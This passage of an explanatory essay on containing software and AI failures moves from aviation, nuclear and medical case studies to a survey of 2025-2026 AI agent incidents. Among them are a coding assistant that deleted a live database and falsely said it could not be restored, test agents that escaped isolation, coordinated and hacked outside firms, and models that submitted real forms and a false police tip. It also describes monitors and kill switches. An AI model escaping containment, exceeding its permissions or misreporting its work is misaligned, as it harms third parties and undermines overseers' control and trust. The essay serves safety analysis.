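For software, most of that evidence concerns how developers built it. Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C* explains that engineers can calculate how often a mechanical part will fail but have no agreed way to calculate this for design errors. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, therefore lists activities for finding and removing such errors, and requires more of them where a failure would do more damage. At the strictest level, developers must trace the code back to its requirements and use tests to show that every condition in a decision can change the result on its own. For a mail filter with the rule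 "delete if older than 90 days and not an invoice", this takes three test messages: an old advertisement, a new advertisement and an old invoice.

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from a list of completed activities, so the best evidence for relying on such a list is the safety record of airliners. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, adds that reliability can be measured in at least some cases, and that engineers who only follow a standard in those cases may miss chances to reduce risk.

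Regulators also accept mathematical proof for some purposes. *AC 00-69*, a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, notes that formal methods can improve the detection of run-time errors. The overflow on Ariane 5 was an error of this kind. Proof takes a lot of work, so engineers separate the few functions that safety depends on from everything else and keep those functions small.

An assurance case starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence and an argument. For the mailbox agent, the top claim might be that the company will never permanently lose a message it needs. This depends on three smaller claims: that deleted messages stay in the bin for 30 days, that somebody checks the bin every week, and that this person can recognise an important message. The company could support the first by deleting some test messages and restoring them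 on day 29. Writing the argument out makes it easier to criticise. For example, a critic might ask who can empty the bin, and the company would have to add a claim about passwords.

Good reasons to trust a design also make testing far more informative. Suppose the engineers' work justifies 95 per cent confidence that a program has no dangerous faults, and it then runs for *n* hours without failing. Let *x* be the probability that a faulty program would have survived that test. The chance of another 10*n* clean hours is then

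(0.95 + 0.05*x*^11)/(0.95 + 0.05*x*),

which is at least 0.96 whatever *x* is. Starting from ignorance, it would be only 1/11, or 9 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby rely on results of this kind when they argue that a new aircraft type needs only about 10,000 hours of testing to support 100,000 hours in its first year. Each year of safe flying then supports the next, when more aircraft are in service.

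However, nearly all of the 96 per cent comes from the original 95. Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving cars, criticises this step-by-step approach when it relies only on testing and experience, and the arithmetic supports his criticism. Suppose an agent has completed a million tasks without a harmful act, and its owner has no other grounds for confidence. The owner could increase the total number of tasks by a ninth at each step, so that each step has a 90 per cent chance of passing without a harmful act. Reaching a billion tasks takes about 66 steps, and the chance of completing them all without a harmful act is 0.9^66, or about one in 1,000, the same as if the owner had gone from a million to a billion in one step. Going slowly lets the owner stop after the first harmful act, which is valuable if the harm from that act is tolerable.

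### What carries over to learned systems

The 3/*t* limit also applies to learned systems, because it doesn't depend on how a program works. The methods that let engineers go beyond it work poorly for these systems. A neural network performs the same arithmetic on every input, so one test can run every line of its code and reveal almost nothing about its behaviour. Its developers can't trace a billion numbers back to requirements. And hardly anyone would claim to be 95 per cent confident that a large language model has no dangerous faults. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore prefer to put guards around the model. They suggest that risks to humanity's survival might call for a failure rate of one in a trillion. If that rate is per hour, demonstrating it by testing would take 340 million years.

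Writing several versions of a program has become much cheaper. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with programs written by 23 AI models in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. In a million further cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many had made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points are nearly in line, that circle is enormous, even though a small one would contain them.

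Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. More than half of that original average came from one bad program, which failed 10,469 times and which the others easily outvoted. The shared mistake was much harder to outvote. About 68 per cent of the possible groups of three never failed, but the rest failed 415 times on average, close to the maximum of 419. Ron and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the method is useful. It probably is for cheap software, but someone who needs a guarantee would have to know whether their group was one that never failed.

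Language models also share mistakes when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that erred chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. Weaker models in the vote may explain part of that gap.

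*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people in earlier research. Some correlation is inevitable, since an event that nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, but the difference between the models and people is still large.

These experiments are relevant to how a developer would count harmful acts, though none of them measured such acts. Nobody can read 3 million transcripts, so another model has to grade most of them. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging other models overrates those less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marks an answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. If the grader finds no harmful acts in 3 million tasks, this may be partly because it shares the agent's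 blind spots. People could check a random sample of the transcripts that the grader passed, but to show that at most one in a million contained missed harm, they would again have to read 3 million.

Frequent releases also limit how much evidence a developer can collect from real use. If customers give an agent 50,000 tasks a day, it needs 60 days to complete 3 million, so a developer that replaces the model every six weeks will never collect enough evidence about any one version. Evidence about the old version applies to the new one only if there is reason to think that the update didn't change the relevant behaviour, and Ariane 5 shows how easily engineers can wrongly assume this.

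A system has no fixed failure rate when an adversary can choose its inputs. Suppose a certain phrase makes an agent forward passwords, and the phrase turns up by chance in one email in a trillion. The odds are more than 300,000 to 1 against it appearing in 3 million ordinary tasks, but an attacker who discovers it can put it in every email. Developers should pay people to search for such phrases before release, but they can't substitute the number of failed attempts for *t* in the formula, because the next attacker may try something that none of the testers thought of.

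## How nuclear, medical and aviation engineering contain failures

When testing can't show that serious failures are rare enough, engineers can still limit the harm each one does. Nuclear, medical and aviation engineers have done this for decades. Some of their safeguards worked against failures nobody had foreseen, and others failed because of a single wrong assumption.

### Three reactor accidents

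No one can list every way a nuclear reactor might fail. Engineers therefore choose a set of design-basis accidents, such as the sudden break of the largest cooling pipe, and build the plant to withstand them. A building that can hold the steam from that break can also hold the steam from a smaller leak, whatever caused it. Metal tubes enclose the fuel, a steel vessel encloses the core, and in most plants a gas-tight containment building encloses both. The industry calls the combination of these layered barriers, backup equipment and emergency plans "defence in depth".

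The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which led Perrow to his theory of normal accidents, began on 28 March 1979. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the sequence in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. Some pumps failed, the reactor shut down automatically, and a valve opened to relieve the pressure. The valve then stuck open, although instruments indicated it had closed, and cooling water poured out as steam. The operators had no gauge for the water level around the core, and they cut back the emergency water supply because they thought the system was too full.

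About half the core melted at Three Mile Island, but the containment building held almost all of the radioactive material, according to the NRC. The roughly 2 million people living nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray. Hours into the accident, hydrogen burned inside the building and raised the pressure to about 28 pounds per square inch. Engineers had designed the building for 60, with a broken pipe in mind. They had correctly estimated how much pressure it might have to withstand, although they had not predicted the stuck valve, the misleading instruments or the operators' mistake.

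On 26 April 1986, the operators at Chernobyl lost control of the nuclear reaction itself and the reactor exploded. It had no containment building like the one at Three Mile Island, so the core lay open to the air. About 60 per cent of its iodine-131 and 30 per cent of its caesium-137 escaped, according to ASNR's *Comparaison entre les principales caractéristiques des conséquences des accidents nucléaires de Tchernobyl* (2021), a table from France's nuclear safety authority. Such a building might not have prevented the disaster, because engineers size them for escaping steam, and a power surge that destroys a reactor within seconds might have broken one open.

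The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had containment, backup generators and batteries. When a magnitude 9 earthquake struck on 11 March 2011, the running reactors shut down and the diesel generators started, according to the *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* by TEPCO, the plant's operator. The shaking was close to what the designers had allowed for, but TEPCO reports that the tsunami that followed was about 13 metres high, whereas the original design had assumed about 3 metres.

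The site originally stood 30 to 35 metres above the sea, but TEPCO dug it down to 10 metres for the first four reactors, mainly to make pumping cooling water cheaper, according to *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, a technical assessment by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Generators and batteries stood in basements, with electrical switchgear on the floor above. The flood left operators with almost no control over several reactors at once. The IAEA describes this as a common-mode (or common-cause) failure that defeated the first three of the plant's five levels of defence. There had been a small warning in 1991, when a corroded pipe leaked and flooded a generator room at the first reactor.

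Another generator in the same basement would have flooded too. A generator on a hill would have been much more useful, and to put one there, engineers would only have needed to consider that the basement might flood, whether from a tsunami, a burst pipe or anything else.

The first reactor also had a cooling system that could have run for about ten hours without power. Its designers had made the valves close if their control circuits lost power, so that radioactive material couldn't escape through the pipes. During the flood, this blocked the cooling that the core needed. Operators had also just closed some valves by hand to stop the reactor from cooling too quickly, and they couldn't reopen them without power. Staff in the emergency centre believed the system was still running, which delayed attempts to restart it. Making valves close by default is therefore a good rule only if engineers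 know which kind of accident to expect.

At Fukushima Daiichi, three cores melted and all three containment vessels eventually leaked. More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes, according to the IAEA's summary, *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015). The vessels still contained much of the radioactive material. Only about 2 per cent of the iodine-131 and 1.3 per cent of the caesium-137 escaped, although 61 per cent of the xenon-133, a gas, did. Japan's Ministry of the Environment (2023), summarising a United Nations report, gives the containments as one reason the consequences were much milder than at Chernobyl. Another was that much of the released material happened to fall on the ocean.

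### What a shared weakness costs

Suppose a plant has three barriers, each of which fails once in every 100 times that someone needs it. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together with a probability of

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. Now suppose that 5 per cent of each barrier's failures come from a cause that disables all three, such as a flood. The probability of losing all three to that cause is

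0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005,

or one in 2,000. The remaining, independent failures add less than one in a million. Sharing one failure in 20 has therefore made the barriers about 500 times less effective.

Adding a fourth barrier that the same flood can reach leaves the chance of all the barriers failing together at one in 2,000. Making every barrier ten times as reliable lowers that chance to one in 20,000, if 5 per cent of failures still have a cause common to all the barriers. Cutting that share to 0.5 per cent instead has the same effect, and may only require moving a generator upstairs.

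The shared portion is hard to measure because joint failures are rare. If the plant needs its barriers once a month, a joint failure that happens once in 2,000 occasions will occur about once in 170 years. Engineers therefore have to estimate it by looking for what the barriers have in common, such as a room, a power supply, a supplier or an administrator's password. The 5 per cent covers only accidents, not failures caused by an AI agent that is looking for the shared weakness.

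### The same fault in two radiotherapy machines

The Therac-20 and Therac-25, two radiation machines for treating cancer, come close to a controlled experiment on containment. Both had the same software fault, which blew fuses on the Therac-20 but killed people on the Therac-25.

Both machines could treat a patient with electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, the machine aimed an electron beam at a metal target, using about 100 times as much current as in electron treatment. A cone-shaped filter then spread the X-rays and absorbed much of them. Without the target and filter in place, this beam could kill the patient. On the Therac-25, a computer controlled both the strength of the beam and the turntable that moved this equipment into place.

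Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, explain how the two settings could come apart:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and moved on to the bottom of the screen.
2. The software began setting the magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds.
3. Within those eight seconds, the operator went back, changed "x" to "e" for electrons and returned to the bottom of the screen.
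4. One part of the program noticed the change and moved the turntable to the electron position. The part that controlled the beam did not notice.
5. The screen indicated that the beam was ready, because the software never checked whether the two settings matched.

The fault occurred only when the operator typed quickly. In March 1986 an experienced operator in Tyler, Texas, triggered it while treating a man who was due to receive 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that the patient received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. The overdose overwhelmed the machine's radiation detectors, so the display showed too small a dose, and the operator pressed the key to continue. The patient died five months later. A second patient at the same centre received an overdose three weeks after the first and died in May.

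The Therac-20 had protective circuits, independent of the software, that kept the beam from turning on in this condition. At the University of Chicago, its fuses blew as often as three times a week when new students arrived, and then not at all for months. The physicist Frank Borger worked out the cause only after hearing about the deaths in Texas. The students were editing the settings in unusual ways and triggering the same fault, which the circuits had protected patients from for years without anyone knowing it existed.

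The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had relied on software to replace many of these circuits in the newer machine. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. Leveson recounts in *Medical Devices* that the analysis still put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without explaining where the number came from. A later analysis gave every kind of software error the same failure rate, one in 10,000 per hour, which *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* compares to doing the same for every type of fault in a car. After an earlier overdose, the company blamed a faulty switch, and its calculations suggested that replacing the switch's design had made the machine 100,000 times safer. Leveson suspects that the company got this figure by multiplying probabilities as if the safeguards were independent.

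A record of safe use would not have revealed the danger either. The Tyler centre had treated more than 500 patients with its Therac-25 before the first overdose there. Four days after the second, the manufacturer told hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape over the switch beneath it. This blocked the known route to overdose, but in January 1987 a different software fault caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington. Across the 11 machines, six patients received massive overdoses before the manufacturer added hardware safeguards.

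This is strong evidence that engineers can contain a failure they did not predict. But the circuits' designers had to know the dangerous condition, a strong beam with nothing to spread it, and be able to detect it electrically. Such a circuit would be much harder to build for an AI agent that writes emails, because no one can specify an electrical test for a harmful sentence.

The Therac-20 also shows a drawback of good containment. Because the fault only blew fuses, nobody investigated it for years, and the manufacturer reused some of the machine's software in the Therac-25. There it was lethal, just as software that had been harmless in an earlier rocket was disastrous in Ariane 5. A company whose barriers keep stopping its agent should therefore find out why before it relaxes them or uses the same agent elsewhere.

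### A simple controller behind a complex one

Protective circuits can turn a beam off, but an aircraft in flight always needs something to fly it. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) describes a solution called the Simplex architecture, in which a complex controller that has not been fully verified flies the aircraft while a simple, verified one stands by.

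Sha introduces the idea with the example of sorting a list. Suppose engineers have a slow sorting program that they have proved correct and a fast one that they can't verify. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not alter its contents, then check that the result is in order, which is quick. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the list is always sorted correctly, however bad the fast program is.

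With an aircraft, engineers often can't tell whether a command is the right one. They can still check whether the backup would be able to recover after it. Take a drone flying towards a wall. Every half second, a small decision program does the following:

1. It reads the drone's position and speed.
2. It takes the complex controller's next command and calculates where the drone will be, and how fast it will be going, half a second later.
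3. It calculates whether the simple controller could still stop the drone from there.
4. If so, it carries out the command. If not, it discards the command and lets the simple controller brake.

Suppose the drone is 30 metres from the wall at 10 metres per second, and can brake or accelerate at 4 metres per second squared. The complex controller orders it to accelerate. Half a second later the drone will be going at 12 metres per second and will be 24.5 metres from the wall. Stopping from that speed takes

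12² / (2 × 4) = 18 metres,

so the decision program allows the command. The complex controller then orders the drone to accelerate again. This would leave it 18 metres from the wall at 14 metres per second, and stopping would take 24.5 metres. The decision program rejects the command, and the simple controller stops the drone with 6.5 metres to spare.

The argument for safety is that the drone starts in a state from which the backup can stop it, and the decision program never allows a command that would take it out of such states. As with the overheating tank, engineers don't need to know how the complex controller works or predict what it will do. But they do need to predict the worst wind, because the argument depends on the drone braking at 4 metres per second squared. If a tailwind cut that to 2.5, stopping from 12 metres per second would take 28.8 metres, and the drone would hit the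 wall.

Sha's verification requirements closely match the three conditions that Winther and Fredriksen set for handing a plant to an AI. The Boeing 777 uses a version of the Simplex design. Its normal controller runs sophisticated software, and its secondary controller uses methods from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. Sha writes that the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary controller can handle.

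Proving a backup controller correct in advance is often difficult. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) removes the need for this proof by having the computer check the backup's plans during operation. The system follows the complex controller only while it holds a backup plan that has passed the check. If no new plan passes, it carries out the last one that did. Engineers can therefore use a more capable backup, but they rely more on the checking program and its model of the vehicle.

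### The 737 MAX

A Simplex monitor that receives a false speed will make the wrong decision even if its logic is correct. False readings contributed to two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, although the software was simple and did what its designers specified.

The Boeing 737 MAX had a function called MCAS that pushed its nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high and the wings might lose lift. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a sensor that was wrong by about 20 degrees. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. A second crash, in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killed 157.

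Boeing's early safety analysis assumed that MCAS could move the tail surface by at most 0.6 degrees. The company later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and MCAS could act again a few seconds after the pilots had corrected it, so the limit on each movement didn't limit the total movement. Similarly, a mail server that caps each batch of deletions at 50 but allows any number of batches doesn't limit how many emails can be deleted.

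Boeing counted on the pilots as a barrier, expecting them to recognise the problem quickly and switch off the motor that moved the tail. But the false reading also set off several other alarms and made the airspeed displays disagree, and Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS had not included these effects. The same faulty sensor both caused the failure and made it harder for the pilots to deal with. Multiplying the chance of a bad sensor by the chance of a slow pilot would have ignored this connection.

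Boeing's redesigned software compares the two sensors' readings and keeps MCAS off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. MCAS can now act only once each time the sensors indicate a problem, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column. These changes don't require anyone to predict how a sensor will fail, but they do rely on the two sensors not failing in the same way at the same time, and on the aircraft being safe to fly without MCAS.

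### Releasing software in stages

Software companies contain failures by releasing an update to a few customers first (staged release), keeping the old version so they can return to it (rollback), and running programs so that one can crash without crashing others (isolation). None of these measures was effective for the update that the security firm CrowdStrike sent out on 19 July 2024.

The CrowdStrike update was a data file for a program that detects attacks on Windows computers. The program supplied 20 values to the part that read the file, but the file required a twenty-first. The program then tried to read memory it shouldn't have, and because it ran in the most privileged part of Windows, the whole computer crashed. CrowdStrike's checking program should have caught the mistake, but it was faulty too. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then some 8.5 million computers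 had crashed, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals and banks. Many could not stay on long enough to receive the correction, so staff had to repair them one at a time.

CrowdStrike let customers delay new versions of the program, but it sent these data files to everyone at once because a delay would leave customers exposed to new attacks. Sending the file to 1 per cent of the affected computers first and waiting an hour would have limited the crashes to about 85,000, even if CrowdStrike knew nothing about the fault. It has since introduced staged releases for these files.

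The same method would help the 10,000 firms whose agents all run on one model. If each firm can lose at most £70,000 in a week, sending an update to 100 firms first for a week's trial puts at most £7 million at risk instead of £700 million. But the trial has to last longer than it takes to discover the harm. People notice a crash within seconds, but they may not notice a false invoice until the accountant looks. However long it lasts, the trial will not reveal a failure that occurs only under conditions the first 100 firms never meet.

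### AI inside nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators are now considering how these methods apply to AI. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the British consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, assumes that AI components will sometimes fail. It is advice to the regulator and not yet a rule.

Adelard describes several ways to justify using an AI in a plant. The easiest to defend is to show that the plant stays safe whatever the AI does. This requires limits that don't themselves depend on AI, such as a program that caps a setting or a physical stop that prevents a valve from opening too far. Engineers must also show that every permitted combination of settings is safe. Adelard points out that a random number generator could pass the same test, so the operator still has to show that the AI is useful enough to be worth having.

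If some outputs could be dangerous, other equipment or people must catch them. A monitor that detects a problem must also be able to hand over control. The Simplex design hands it to a conventional backup, but Adelard, like Rueß and Burton, expects that one will seldom be available. Control will then probably pass to a person. The 737 MAX suggests how dangerous this can be when the person has seconds to act and the same fault has corrupted the instrument readings. Winther and Fredriksen can rely on a backup because they consider adding AI to plants that already have a working control program.

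Adelard also warns against treating an AI's own confidence score as a probability or using it in reliability calculations. A monitor built on that score would share the AI's weaknesses, just as the generators in the same basement at Fukushima were exposed to the same flood. The developer can also argue that an AI's remaining risks are acceptable because it prevents larger ones. To support that argument, the developer must estimate how often the AI will fail, which again requires predicting its behaviour.

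AI that only proposes things is easier to accommodate. If conventional software can reliably evaluate component designs, an AI that produces ten bad designs for every good one may still be worth using, for the same reason that Sha could use an unverified sorting program.

Adelard expects that identifying every possible sequence of actions is unlikely to be feasible for AI that plans and carries out long sequences across several systems. It would confine such AI to work that does not affect safety, or to settings where outside limits make every possible behaviour safe, such as an enclosed space for a robot. It recommends that regulators first develop their methods on AI with limited control, such as the ability to adjust one valve.

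Developers in other fields are moving faster. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI agents proposed or built for power systems, vehicles and robots, large computing centres and communication networks. In all four fields it finds little use of formal verification or of monitoring during operation, and no safety guarantees that account for changed conditions or attack. It recommends graded certification of the kind aviation already uses.

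## How well AI agents have been contained

Companies can limit AI agents by giving them narrow permissions, allowing only reversible actions, capping their spending, and keeping them away from live systems, which customers depend on. Several of the best-known failures of 2025 and 2026 happened where such a limit was missing or where nobody had checked that it worked.

### A deleted database

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that an AI coding assistant from the company Replit had deleted his project's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had told the assistant to change nothing without permission. As with Yue's inbox, the instruction did not block the assistant's access, and it could still alter live data while it worked on the code. The assistant then told Lemkin that he could not restore the database, but the restoration worked when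 he tried it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. With that separation, the same mistake would have destroyed only test data. The backup limited the harm, but only because Lemkin ignored what the assistant told him about it. Users therefore need to know how to undo an agent's actions without asking the agent.

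### The July 2026 intrusion

OpenAI's test environment had much stronger barriers than Lemkin's project. The company was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could hack. OpenAI (2026) described the environment as highly isolated, with no direct internet access and a connection only to an internal service for installing software. Agents working on different tasks were also supposed to have no contact with each other.

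OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure the most the models could do. It had monitors that read models' written reasoning but did not run them on these tests, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

The agents found previously unknown flaws, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They had also found a way to exchange messages. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that independent investigators counted 1,200 agents that did so, 700 of which joined the attack. The barrier around the agents and the barriers between them depended on the same internal service, so this was a common-cause failure, which turned hundreds of separate tests into one joint effort.

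The agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Some private test material ended up in a public dataset. They also entered an application run by a customer of Modal, another firm, used a few accounts on other services, and gained full control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers. The intrusion did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products.

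Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own systems. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July, when OpenAI's agents were still active inside the company's own network. The victim's defences therefore ended the break-in, and a less capable victim might not have had such defences.

The agents' aims also limited the damage. They were trying to get credit for ExploitGym tasks, and Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". An agent with the same access and a destructive goal could have done far more harm, so the small amount of damage is only weak evidence that the barriers worked.

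OpenAI missed several warning signs before the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team closed the route it knew about, rebuilt the affected service and let testing resume, but by 8 July the agents had found another way out. The people leading the response to the outage did not know how significant the earlier observations were. Closing one route is a reasonable response to an accidental fault, but it is much less reasonable when agents are still looking for other routes.

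OpenAI calculates that its present monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That figure may overstate how effective they are, because the company improved its monitoring knowing what had happened. OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

One regularity could have helped without anyone predicting a single action. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore

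(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Removing impossible tasks, or rewarding agents for reporting that they are stuck, would put less pressure on the barriers.

### Connections left open

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own hacking tests. In six of them, its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The test environments, built by an outside company called Irregular, were connected to the internet because of a misconfiguration, so the models did not have to escape from them. The instructions stated that the environments had no internet connection.

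In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing before Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to contact the third.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this isn't the attack rate for models with an open connection, because some of those runs may not have had one. The search also missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth break-in, which happened in January 2026 but which the company found only in August. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

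On 5 August Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into an outside service during a test. *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* (Griffin and Metz) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reports that Meta learned of the break-in from Irregular, whose misconfiguration had again left the internet accessible. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed a similar case the day before, in which a model attacked a real website with the same name as a fictional target. A problem at one supplier had thus caused containment to fail at three competing developers.

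*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October 2026, describes incidents that were milder but closer to everyday use. Models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that was restricted or cost money, and got round limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

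One model was supposed to fill in a practice version of a government form. Several times, when the practice version failed to open or the model closed it by accident, the model submitted the real form instead, according to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*. Another model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* explains that the model's instructions ruled out steps such as logging in but did not mention submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody acted on it.

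A browser that let the model read pages but not submit forms would have prevented the false police tip, even if nobody had foreseen it. A longer list of forbidden actions would have helped only if its author had thought to include submitting forms.

### What the laboratories changed

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that its tests had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It added a program that blocks attempts to escape before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to confirm that every task is solvable and to check the isolation before each evaluation.

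Anthropic also wants testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that there is no internet access. A false claim had given the models a reason to treat real companies as part of a simulation. The new wording does not block internet access, but it removes one cause of attacks.

In October Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards are reliable, according to ANI's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. In the company's tests, its new blocking tools stopped every one of the reported cases. That was to be expected, because Anthropic already knew about those cases. A test on an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour would be more informative.

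OpenAI had another failure after it began tightening its controls. On 20 September, a model in training reached the internet through a configuration mistake, and the company suspended its main training work for almost two weeks, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. OpenAI also had its own agents attack the few connections it had kept for purposes such as logging, and they found weaknesses in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

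OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes the safeguards that followed. During training, the company gives its most advanced models a stored copy of the web instead of live internet access. Several layers of isolation separate these models from the outside, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to get through them. OpenAI also monitors all internal use of models that have tools, because it concluded that it should not rely on isolation alone.

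A system called Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

1. Each research job receives an identity number when it starts.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the computers running the model check that the number is still authorised.
3. If a person or a monitor has ordered a halt, they refuse.
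4. If Control Room itself breaks down, they refuse every job.

The default in step 4 is easier to justify than the one for Fukushima's valves, because a research job that stops unexpectedly wastes money but endangers nobody.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds start only with the order to halt. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If they use all that time, the 35 seconds make up less than 2 per cent of the delay. In July, OpenAI took eight days to notice anything after the break-in began. Control Room also can't stop a program that an agent has left running on somebody else's computer.

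These measures apply mainly to research. Employees and customers want agents that can use the live internet, and for these agents OpenAI relies more on the model behaving well and on controls in the surrounding software. Before a model moves to wider use, OpenAI requires a safety review, which has to forecast how the model will behave in new conditions where it is no longer isolated. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges how hard it is to make these safety arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

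### Bad practice or growing capability

| Disclosed in 2026 | Developer | What was meant to hold | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | isolated test environment | previously unknown flaws |
| 30 July to 9 September | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta | test environments without internet | connection left open |
| late September | OpenAI | training environment without internet | configuration mistake |
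| 9 October | Anthropic | instructions and limits on using websites | models ignored, misread or evaded them |

On one reading of these incidents, developers contained their agents badly but could contain them well. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Heidy Khlaaf, a former auditor of high-risk systems such as those in nuclear plants, points out that OpenAI's environment was never truly sealed because it allowed a connection for installing software. Nuclear plants often physically isolate their high-risk systems. Woodward and Rogoyski add that regulators have focused on the terms for releasing models and paid too little attention to how people deploy them.

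The other reading is that containment will fail more often as models improve. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Booth that people should prepare for a world in which even best practice isn't good enough. An OpenAI employee said the company always tries to patch escape routes but can't patch everything a creative AI might do. Models that work for longer also have more chances to do something unwanted. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the company paused access to one such model after limited internal use revealed kinds of failure that its tests had missed.

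The first reading fits more of the incidents. Leaving a connection open is a basic mistake that required no advance in AI. But the harm that followed depended on the model's capability. A language model from 2022 with the same open connection probably wouldn't have broken into anything. Developers will keep making configuration mistakes, and each one will matter more if models are more capable of exploiting it.

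The weaknesses that OpenAI's own agents found are harder to classify, because they show both that strong models can find holes in an environment that experts have just tightened and that a developer can find them first. Finding them first helps the developer only if it fixes holes faster than new software and better models reveal others.

Both readings give too little weight to how often agents try to escape. Anthropic deliberately trained a model in 80 flawed environments where cheating had earned rewards or could have. In simulations, that model attacked the systems around it, while several of Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. Better training might therefore reduce escapes even as models become more capable, but good behaviour in a simulation is weaker evidence if the model can tell it is in one.

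The number of incidents alone doesn't show how well agents are contained. If a developer has 10 escapes in a million runs one year and 20 in 10 million the next, the total doubles but the rate falls from one in 100,000 to one in 500,000. The total also rises when people search harder for incidents, as Anthropic's late discovery of a break-in from January shows.

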